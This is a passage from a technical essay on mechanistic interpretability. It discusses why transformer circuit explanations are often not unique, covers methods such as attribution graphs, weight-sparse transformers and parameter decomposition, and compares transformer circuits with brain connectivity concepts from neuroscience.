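Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap heavily, so the total exaggerates how much the explanations disagree. The networks are also far simpler than transformers, but the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. However, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may also have fewer alternative explanations,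 but nobody can check every circuit in one.

Wiring diagrams don't spare neuroscientists this problem, since several different sets of neurons could also be called the fly's feeding circuit.

### How far these objections go

One reply is that researchers use a circuit to answer a particular question, and different tests suit different questions. In the framework of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a claim about a circuit has to specify the graph, the important paths, the measure of difference, and the pairs of reference and contrast inputs. They also treat the dataset as part of the behaviour that a circuit explains. Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own results. Researchers who want the Mary-and-John circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should replace activations with zeros. If they want to know how the model chooses between names, they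 should replace activations with an average over contrast sentences.

This is a good answer to disagreements about the contrast input and to some about the metric. It is less convincing when two scoring methods are used to answer the same question but select different nodes, as Li and Subramani found. Then at least one method is probably giving poor estimates, or several circuits fit equally well.

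Alternative circuits can make different predictions about what a model will do. This matters even under the view, considered by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behavior and helps people control it. For the capped reader, either A or B is enough to activate Y, so a circuit containing only A wrongly implies that silencing A will silence Y. An explanation that lists both inputs and states that either is enough avoids this error. Circuits that represent such alternatives would be more useful than a single minimal set of edges.

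Shi and colleagues' reply is to treat each circuit as a hypothesis that can fail. They developed three strict tests:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- The model without the circuit should retain no information about how well the full model does the task.
- The circuit should have no unnecessary edges. To judge this, they add random paths to the circuit and see how much removing an edge from one of those changes the result.

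Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits failed all three. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test detected no problem, and the researchers didn't measure how often it would miss one.

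The circuits did much better in an easier comparison, where the Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. So the methods find something real about how the model works, even if the researcher partly chooses exactly what the circuit includes.

Li and Subramani suggest that low specificity might not be a fault either. A model may use the same general-purpose components for many tasks, and this may help it generalise. If so, the shared components are worth studying, but a circuit made up mostly of them shouldn't be named after one task.

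### Models that change the sum

All the circuits above come from models with an ordinary residual stream, but some recent models replace it. Hyper-connections give each token position several parallel streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe a more stable version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Each layer updates the streams as follows:

new streams = mix × old streams + write × layer(read × old streams)

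The "read" weights combine the streams into one vector of the usual size, which is the layer's input. The "write" weights determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the "mix" weights move information between streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using this design in two large open-weight models, the bigger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form with four streams.

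Xie and colleagues show that the result over many layers is still a sum with one term for each layer's output, but each term is now multiplied by every later mixing step. Suppose a component writes its output to the first of two streams, and the next mixing step moves 10% of each stream to the other. A later component that takes 80% of its input from the first stream and 20% from the second receives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of that output. To get the virtual weight between the two components, researchers would have to multiply the usual product of output and input weights by 0.74.

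The mixing weights are never negative, and each row and column adds up to one, so mixing doesn't change the total across streams. Adding up the streams therefore gives something close to an ordinary residual stream, with each layer's output multiplied by its total write weight. But a layer can give some streams more weight than others when reading them, so the total alone doesn't determine the layer's input.

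The read, write and mix weights also depend on the input, which is a bigger complication. A virtual weight can then differ from one token to the next, and patching one message can change how the model routes others. As with attention, researchers have to choose whether to freeze the weights. Freezing makes contributions add up again but hides how the model computed the weights.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) made this choice in *Ablate and Rescue*, a study of a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. They froze the mixing weights, set two streams to zero, and then restored one of the two. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75 to 81% of the damage on average, so the two were largely redundant. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their check that the model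 knew the answer, so they measured changes in its predictions rather than its accuracy. They note that most existing interpretability methods assume a single stream.

In practice the streams may mix less than the design allows. *cmHC* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the mixing weights often leave each stream nearly unchanged. In such a model, the sum would be nearly as easy to trace as an ordinary one, apart from the read and write weights. The paper proposes a way to make the streams mix more, which would make tracing harder.

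Attention residuals change the sum in a different way. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for a layer's input, which is

input = α₀ × embedding + α₁ × output 1 + α₂ × output 2 + …

Each layer has its own set of α weights, which come from a softmax over the earlier outputs and so add up to one. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the earlier outputs as "individually addressable", because a layer can scale one down without affecting what other layers receive. This makes the link between each pair of layers more like a private connection than it is in a shared stream, although α scales a whole output and the receiving layer's input weights still select directions within it.

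Cancellation also works differently, because C's −2 removes A's 2 only for layers that give both outputs the same weight. A component can therefore no longer cancel another's output for every later layer at once. And because the softmax weights sum to 1, cutting one edge strengthens the rest unless the researcher freezes the weights. For example, if three outputs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the second and recomputing the softmax raises the others to 0.71 and 0.29.

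Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so one version saves memory by grouping the layers into blocks and adding up the outputs within each block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Later blocks can weight earlier blocks differently, but they still receive the outputs within each block as a plain sum.

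## Circuits built from learned features or sparse weights

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small adds the outputs of 3,072 neurons to the stream. An edge from that layer to a later component can therefore carry many unrelated signals, and patching the edge replaces all of them. This may partly explain why Li and Subramani found much the same heads and MLPs in the circuits for different tasks. Single neurons were more specific, but few recurred from one example to the next.

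Researchers have tried to get better units by replacing the MLPs with learned features, training models with so few weights that a person can follow them, or splitting the weights of an ordinary model into simpler pieces.

### Replacing the MLPs with learned features

A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. It has far more hidden units, called features, than the MLP has neurons, and its training penalises having many of them active at once. Since few features are active on any one token, people can often work out what a feature responds to.

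Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

imitated output of MLP L = sum of (activity × write vector for layer L) over all features in layers 1 to L

They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

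When the researchers replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its imitation, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence, which made the test harder. Still, a replacement that gives a different top token on half of these prompts can't reliably explain the model's answers.

They therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, it adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the imitation. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

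### How to compute an edge between two features

Nonlinear steps normally stop the effects of earlier features on a later one from adding up. In the local replacement model they do add up, because the features bypass the MLPs and freezing turns attention and normalisation into multiplication by fixed numbers. A feature's input, before its threshold, is then an exact sum with one term for each edge:

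edge value = activity of the source × weight from source to target on this prompt

The weight covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a source feature has an activity of 3 and writes (1, 0), and a target feature at a later position reads along (0, 1). One head gives the source's position half of its attention, and its value and output weights turn (1, 0) into (0, 4). The weight is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the edge value is 3 × 2 = 6. On another prompt, the features and their read and write vectors would be the same, but the head might give the source's position only a tenth of its attention, and the edge value would fall to 1.2.

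The resulting attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens and possible output tokens, plus error nodes for the corrections. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, since the transcoder didn't capture whatever produced that part of the MLP's output. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, and group similar features by hand.

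### A graph for adding 36 and 59

One of the published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In outline, it has four stages:

1. At the two numbers, some features respond to the last digit, some to the whole number and some to its approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, one group of features responds because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other groups combine the approximate sizes.
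3. These groups activate features for "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is about 92".
4. Together, those activate features for "the sum ends in 95", and the model answers 95.

The second stage is needed because a feature can't recognise a sum in one step. Its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose this input is above the feature's threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, since they use the same first numbers and the same second numbers, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6, unless earlier features had already combined particular pairs of digits.

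If the graph is right, it should be possible to disrupt the last digit and the approximate size separately. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features. When they reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the features for "about 92" stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The test therefore supports the separation of the two paths more strongly than the details of the arithmetic.

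A companion paper led by Jack Lindsey applies the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How much the graphs capture

Error nodes give a rough measure of how much a graph misses. In one example from the 18-layer model, features and input tokens supplied 80% of the input to the other nodes, counting influential nodes more heavily, and error nodes supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, because an error early in a chain breaks every path that runs through it. Error nodes can make up much more of the graph on unusual prompts. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

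Even a graph with few errors may describe the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this with sorting algorithms, which can reach the same result by different steps. A cross-layer transcoder is particularly prone to shortcuts because one feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it hid a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other that was visible when each layer had its own transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of logical operations whose real circuits are known, that these transcoders can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same answers.

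Experiments on the original model partly support the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for links between nearby layers than for long chains.

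### Tracing attention as well

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph shows what an induction head copies but omits the matching step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

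Researchers can split up match scores too, because the query and the key are each a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs grows quickly: 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs for a single head. Kamath and colleagues built attributions of this kind later in 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this made progress on explaining attention patterns but usually didn't produce simple circuits, because the attention computation is spread over many heads.

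### One prompt or all prompts

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, so it avoids most interference weights. But an edge found on one prompt may not matter on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Graphs for the same word can therefore consist of different features, and researchers have to judge whether the graphs show the same mechanism.

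The features also have virtual weights that don't depend on the prompt, but these bring back the interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore adjusted each weight according to how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (source activity × target activity) / average target activity

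This adjustment removed many of the puzzling connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the adjusted weight as similar to the paper's own measure of effectiveness. However, the adjustment can make a tiny weight look important just because two features often occur together. It also hides inhibition, because two features are never active together if one reliably silences the other. Single-prompt graphs can miss inhibition too, because they leave out silent features by default, even when the model's answer depends on a feature having been silenced.

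Global weights were easiest to interpret when the researchers kept only features that are active in two-digit addition. For instance, features that promote answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. So the mechanism in the graph for 36 + 59 extends to other sums, but to find this out, the researchers needed a domain in which they could run all 10,000 problems.

### Training a model with few connections

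Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the model's weights sparse instead of replacing parts of the model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

Sparse weights give the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, a meaning they don't have in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make most of the weights non-zero, so the choice of axes matters. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the stream, and each edge is one non-zero weight. A neuron still reaches later neurons through the shared stream, but it writes to only a few channels, and few components read from each of them.

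To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task with every other node fixed at its average activity. At the same level of task performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

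The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so someone might find the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

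A circuit that decides whether to close one list or two nested ones is harder to read. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the researchers' description have another 1,217. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. These mistakes are better evidence for the circuit than its small size is, because nobody had used long lists to find the circuit.

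Individual weights may also be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

The main drawback of sparse models is inefficiency. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. The researchers also trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activity between the two. When they changed a sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

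### Do the sparse circuits describe the full model?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. But the circuits often didn't work the way the full model did.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that follows an arbitrary rule: complete "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about Leo with "is". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. For a sensible version of the task, completing the sentence with "she" or "he", the circuit needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task that the model never learned.

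Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the pronoun task, one head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit answered correctly only because the remaining value channels hardly responded to anything except names. Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

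The most serious failure was on new sentences. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the gender of the first name. When the two names differ in gender, choosing the opposite gender to the second name gives the same answer. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with names of different genders, then tested them on sentences with two names of the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They used the opposite-gender rule, which the full model evidently didn't rely on.

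Drori blames the search method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori's choice to replace deleted nodes with zeros, where Gao and colleagues used averages, may also be part of the problem. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation also contributes, because deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final rescaling step then amplifies whatever remains. Freezing the scale led to much larger circuits. Gao and colleagues had warned that their test measured faithfulness imperfectly.

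One reply to Drori's post explains this more generally. With enough nodes to delete, a search can find a set of deletions whose effects happen to cancel out. The reply proposes letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary nodes to delete, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the worst choice.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this kind of test into the training of a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It starts with an ordinary trained model and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

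W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. Merullo and colleagues' singular value decomposition also produces pieces of this form, but it depends only on the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the pieces by their effect on the model's output and allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate messages in superposition.

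A small extra network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for a given token. Training pushes these values down while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when unnecessary pieces are weakened or deleted in any combination. It tests both random combinations and ones an optimiser chooses to disrupt the output most.

The combinations matter because parts can cancel each other, as A and C do in the toy stream. Under a test that deletes all the unnecessary parts together, both could count as unnecessary, but under the stricter test both must count as necessary.

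Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were needed at each position. Keeping only the pieces with some estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Performance was noticeably worse, though the model still wrote similar text. The decomposition partly withstood a weak adversary with 20 steps of optimisation, but a stronger one with 160 steps destroyed the model's output. The researchers argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

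With the same number of active units, the pieces reproduced the MLPs' contribution to the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objective, but the pieces still performed better on tests that differed from their training.

Unlike transcoders, the method splits attention weights into pieces in the same way as MLP weights. These pieces usually span several heads, which fits how hard it is to find simple attention circuits one head at a time. In one example, a query piece that responds to certain forms of verbs like "is" works with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

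### Where each kind of edge exists

| Method | What an edge is | Where the edge exists |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | One feature's contribution to another's input | In a replacement model, on one input |
| Weight-sparse transformer | A non-zero weight | In the model itself, on every input |
| Parameter decomposition | One piece's estimated influence on another | Between parts of the model's own weights, on particular inputs |

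An edge in an attribution graph can be correct for the replacement model but have no counterpart in the original model, as the hidden Copenhagen chain suggests. Checking an edge requires intervening in the original model.

A weight in a sparse transformer is part of the model, and a zero weight means that the two nodes have no direct connection. But Drori disputes the choice of a few such weights as the explanation of a task. As with the links in Wang's map, even a permanent edge may carry no signal on a given input.

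Parameter decomposition keeps the original model's weights, but a matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, so the fact that the pieces add up to the original matrix is no evidence that the model uses those particular pieces. The deletion tests give some evidence that it does, and so does an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues edited the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The edges between pieces are less permanent than the pieces, because researchers calculate them from the model's activity on particular texts.

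## Whether "circuit" names the same kind of object in brains and transformers

A zero weight in a sparse transformer rules out a direct link between two nodes on every input, whereas a missing arrow in an attribution graph may only mean that a feature was inactive on one prompt. Neuroscientists also use "connection" for several different things, but they have a separate term for each.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

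Park and Friston (2013), in *Structural and Functional Brain Networks*, distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Structural connectivity is which parts send axons to which others. Two parts have functional connectivity if their activity varies together, for whatever reason. Effective connectivity, as in the worm atlas, is the causal influence of one part on another, which researchers often estimate using a model of how the parts interact. The terms apply to single neurons as well as to whole brain regions.

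Two neurons that share no synapse can still have functional connectivity, for example because a third neuron drives both. A synapse can also have little effect at a given moment. Stephan, Tittgemeyer and colleagues (2009) give two reasons in *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models*: recent activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse within milliseconds, and a signal's effect can depend on the receiving neuron's voltage and on other signals that have just arrived nearby.

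Functional and effective connectivity are easier to confuse. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, describe two studies of people losing consciousness under anaesthesia. The first found that past activity in one area of the cortex predicted later activity in another better as people lost consciousness. That is functional connectivity, because one signal can predict another without causing it. The second study compared causal models and found that one that included the thalamus, a deep brain structure the researchers had not recorded, did better than those with only the recorded cortical areas. Transformer researchers can record every component, so they don't have to infer unrecorded ones.

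The three terms have rough counterparts in a transformer.

| Connectivity | In a brain | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | One neuron has a synapse onto another | One component comes early enough to feed another, with some virtual weight between them |
| Functional | Two neurons tend to fire together | Two MLP neurons tend to be active together |
| Effective | Stimulating one neuron changes another's activity | Patching what one component sends changes what another does |

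By this analogy, the table of synapses for the knee jerk describes structural connectivity, while the diagram of the Mary-and-John circuit mostly describes effective connectivity.

*Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* defines effective connectivity differently, as the structural connections plus a model of how each node behaves. Anyone with a transformer's code and weights would then already have its complete effective connectivity. But Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a complete mathematical description of a model would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in a specific context. Researchers would still have to work out which parts matter.

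### What a missing link excludes

The main argument for a difference in kind is that missing links are informative about a brain but not about what a transformer has learned. GPT-2 small's 156 components form 24,180 ordered pairs, and its architecture allows edges in only 11,298 of them, or 47%. The others would run backwards or between heads in the same layer. These exclusions are the same in every model with this layout, trained or untrained, so they can't be used to learn what a particular model has learned. In the worm, only 2.5% of possible synaptic links exist, and identifying which ones gives information about the worm itself.

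A definition of causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science makes the argument more precise. One thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. If an experimenter could hold every other cell in the knee-jerk reflex fixed, including the inhibitory interneurons, nothing done to the sensory neuron would affect the hamstring motor neurons through synapses. The sensory neuron is therefore not a direct cause of their activity.

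Suppose an MLP neuron in a transformer has a virtual weight of 0.01 onto a reader. Setting the neuron's activity to 1,000 would add 10 to the reader's input, so the neuron is a direct cause. Since virtual weights are almost never exactly zero, nearly every possible edge in GPT-2 small would pass the same test. This is an inference from the definition, but it explains why circuit researchers who want a diagram with a few dozen arrows must also decide how much an edge has to matter for a particular task.

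The argument is strongest for single neurons. In living people, researchers map the links between whole regions with scans that estimate where bundles of axons run. Park and Friston note that these scans may miss weak long-range connections, so at this scale anatomy is better treated as evidence about whether one region influences another than as proof that it doesn't.

Stephan and colleagues tested how useful that evidence is. They used dynamic causal modelling, which describes the activity of several regions with an equation of this form (simplified here to one context):

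change in activity = (A + u × B) × activity + C × input

A contains the usual strengths of the links between regions, and B contains the changes to those strengths in a particular context, such as a task. The number u is 1 in that context and 0 otherwise, and C determines where the stimulus enters. The researchers fitted models of four visual areas to scans of 12 people making decisions about written words. Each model started with a range of plausible strengths for every link, centred on zero. They varied how these ranges depended on the estimated probability that a link exists anatomically, across 64 versions.

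The best version allowed a wider range of strengths for the more probable links, but it still let an improbable link have some strength. Versions that ignored anatomy did substantially worse. *Structurally informed models of directed brain connectivity*, a 2025 review, considers it unclear whether anatomy usefully constrains models of directed influence between whole regions. A missing arrow in such a model is therefore closer to a missing arrow in a transformer circuit than to a missing synapse in the knee-jerk reflex.

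### Can nearly perpendicular weights replace missing synapses?

One objection is that a component that writes to the residual stream has almost no direct effect on one that reads from it if their directions are nearly perpendicular, so the direct link between them is effectively absent. Wang found many pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that are closer to perpendicular than chance would produce, which suggests that training limits direct interaction between some components.

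The objection is reasonable for ordinary inputs. If a neuron's virtual weight onto a reader is 0.01 and its activity never exceeds 5, its direct contribution never exceeds 0.05, which will rarely matter to a reader whose input is far from its threshold. Researchers who know how active each writer gets can calculate such limits from the weights, without activation patching.

But many writers can together have a large effect on a reader even when each has only a small one. Directions in GPT-2 small typically overlap by about 0.036 by chance. If 1,000 neurons each have an activity of 1, and their overlaps with a reader are that size with random signs, their combined contribution is typically about 1.1 (0.036 times the square root of 1,000), slightly more than that of a single perfectly aligned neuron with the same activity. Layer normalisation also lets a writer change the scale of a reader's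 input even when the virtual weight between them is zero.

Nearly perpendicular weights keep one component's influence on another small only while the component writing to the residual stream stays within its usual range of activity, which an unusual input or an experiment could change. A missing synapse rules out direct synaptic influence however active the sending neuron is. Nearly perpendicular weights can therefore serve much the same practical purpose as missing synapses, but only after someone has established the range of activity. Weight-sparse transformers are more like brains in this respect because most of their weights are exactly zero. The difference therefore depends on a network's architecture and training, and need not separate all artificial networks from all brains.

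### Neuroscientists also use function to draw circuits

A second objection is that researchers also select what to include in a brain circuit. The fly's feeding circuit could have from 14 to 455 neurons, depending on the test. Friston and colleagues report that effective connectivity originally referred to the simplest circuit diagram that could explain a set of recorded responses. Researchers using dynamic causal modelling still look for a model that is both accurate and simple, much as those studying transformers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a transformer's behaviour.

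The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell writes in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* that much of neuroscience has been a project of isolating functions. He thinks tightly controlled experiments made neurons seem dedicated to particular tasks, and that they might not have seemed so under more varied conditions. Transformer circuits have a similar weakness, since which components are included depends on the contrast inputs and the measure of success.

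The philosopher Aliya Rumana adds in the same discussion that neuroscientists can rarely alter the details of a structure directly, so they mostly learn how it responds by changing the task. She recommends first finding the parts whose activity triggers a behaviour, then examining the structure that gives this activity its effects. Merullo and colleagues worked in the same order, starting with attention heads that patching had identified and then examining the links between them in the weights.

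The objection shows that brain circuits don't come with their boundaries already drawn, but a missing arrow still means something different in the two kinds of circuit. Changing the test of function that researchers use to choose the neurons of the feeding circuit can add or remove neurons, but it can't create a synapse between two of them. In a circuit of attention heads, a different test can add an arrow between two heads that were already in the diagram. The closest counterpart of such a circuit in neuroscience is therefore a model of effective connectivity, not the knee-jerk reflex.

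### The case that both are Sherringtonian circuits

A Sherringtonian account can leave out the biology and keep only nodes and weighted connections. Barack and Krakauer call this the algorithmic level. They note that the same circuit can have different implementations, so an algorithmic description doesn't have to mention neurons.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, write that mechanistic interpretability "aligns with the Sherringtonian view", since both take individual neurons and the connections between them as the main units of explanation. On this reading, "circuit" could name the same kind of object in brains and transformers, with attention heads as the nodes and virtual weights as the connections. The shared stream that carries the signals wouldn't matter, because an algorithmic description can leave out how signals get between nodes.

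This is a strong case, and the Mary-and-John circuit fits it fairly well, but the circuit combines Sherringtonian nodes with Hopfieldian messages. On the Sherringtonian view, as Barack and Krakauer describe it, individual nodes carry the representations. In this circuit, the message from an inhibition head to a name mover is a direction in a space that all the components share, and representing information in such a space is characteristic of the Hopfieldian view.

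Attention is also hard to describe as a fixed network. In 2021, Barack and Krakauer wrote that nobody had yet described a way to compute by quickly rearranging the connections between nodes. They were discussing brains, but attention does something like this. A head takes information from one earlier word in one sentence and from a different word in the next, although its weights stay the same. The B term in dynamic causal modelling also lets the strength of a link vary with context, so this variation does not by itself distinguish transformers from brains, though it does distinguish both from a simple table of fixed weights.

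An algorithmic description may also leave out something that matters. Rumana gives the example of people stopping a movement they have already started. In 2004, Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that a region at the front of the brain sends the stop signal along a shorter pathway than the one carrying the movement command, so the stop signal can catch up. This explanation depends on pathway length, which a list of connection signs and strengths would omit. Signals in a transformer can't catch up with each other this way, because each layer starts only after the previous one finishes.

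Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. They cite a 2016 study in which image networks with residual connections kept working after researchers removed entire layers, and later work that found similar robustness in language models. They think this robustness is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account and fits the Hopfieldian view better, because the layers seem to refine a shared representation gradually.

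The fact that a transformer can keep working after losing a layer doesn't seem to be strong enough evidence that it lacks circuits like those in brains. Removing a layer takes away its contribution to the residual stream, but later layers still receive what the earlier ones wrote. Several components may also be able to do the same job, as the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit can. Brain circuits can have spare parts too. The knee jerk, for example, doesn't depend on any single sensory neuron. Robustness does make it less likely that a behaviour has one minimal circuit.

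### The residual stream as a state space

The case for a difference in kind can also start from the residual stream itself. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the stream as a point moving through a space, with the model's layers in place of time. They ran 1,000 passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the stream at the last token before every attention step and every MLP, which gave 64 snapshots of 4,096 numbers for each passage.

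Each coordinate of the stream was usually strongly correlated with the same coordinate in the next snapshot. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising because the stream has no privileged basis. But adding a small vector to a large one changes each coordinate only slightly in any basis, so much of the correlation could come from the way the stream accumulates contributions.

They also plotted each number against the rate at which it changed from layer to layer. The paths made about 11 rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. The rotations may be less remarkable than they look, because anything that repeatedly rises and falls tends to trace loops on such a plot. The point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative.

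Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream to new positions and observed where it went next. The positions lay on a grid spanning the two directions in which the stream varied most. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its original path. Moves at the first layer often left it far from that path, and moves near the last layer had an even larger effect. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model has stable channels that correct errors. But they used only one prompt, and each move also replaced everything outside the two chosen directions with an average.

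Fernando and Guitchounts warn that the search for circuits may repeat a mistake from early neuroscience, which looked for single neurons that each stood for one concept. One might also argue, though they don't, that if the model's computation is one state moving through a space, it has no circuits of the kind found in brains, and the arrows in a circuit diagram are only an analyst's way of dividing up the movement.

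The state-space approach came from neuroscience, where researchers use it to describe populations of real neurons. Barack and Krakauer argue that any system that works through node-to-node connections can also be described as moving through a space, although the reverse may not hold. So a state-space description of a transformer can't show that it lacks circuits. In one respect, a transformer is unusually easy to break into parts, because each change in the residual stream is exactly the sum of what particular components wrote to it.

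Brains and transformers still differ in how the nodes of a circuit relate to the space. In a recording from a brain, each axis is usually the activity of one neuron, so the circuit's nodes are also the axes of the space. In a transformer, the heads and MLPs write into the residual stream, where no axis corresponds to a single head or MLP. A neuron's activity can both represent something and be the signal that its axon carries to other cells, whereas an attention head's output reaches other components only after it is added to the residual stream.

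*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* argues that different interpretability tools answer questions at different levels of analysis. That would make circuits and state spaces complementary. For instance, a state-space description could show that a model settles on one of two names, and a circuit could show which attention heads contribute to that choice.

### The same role with different parts

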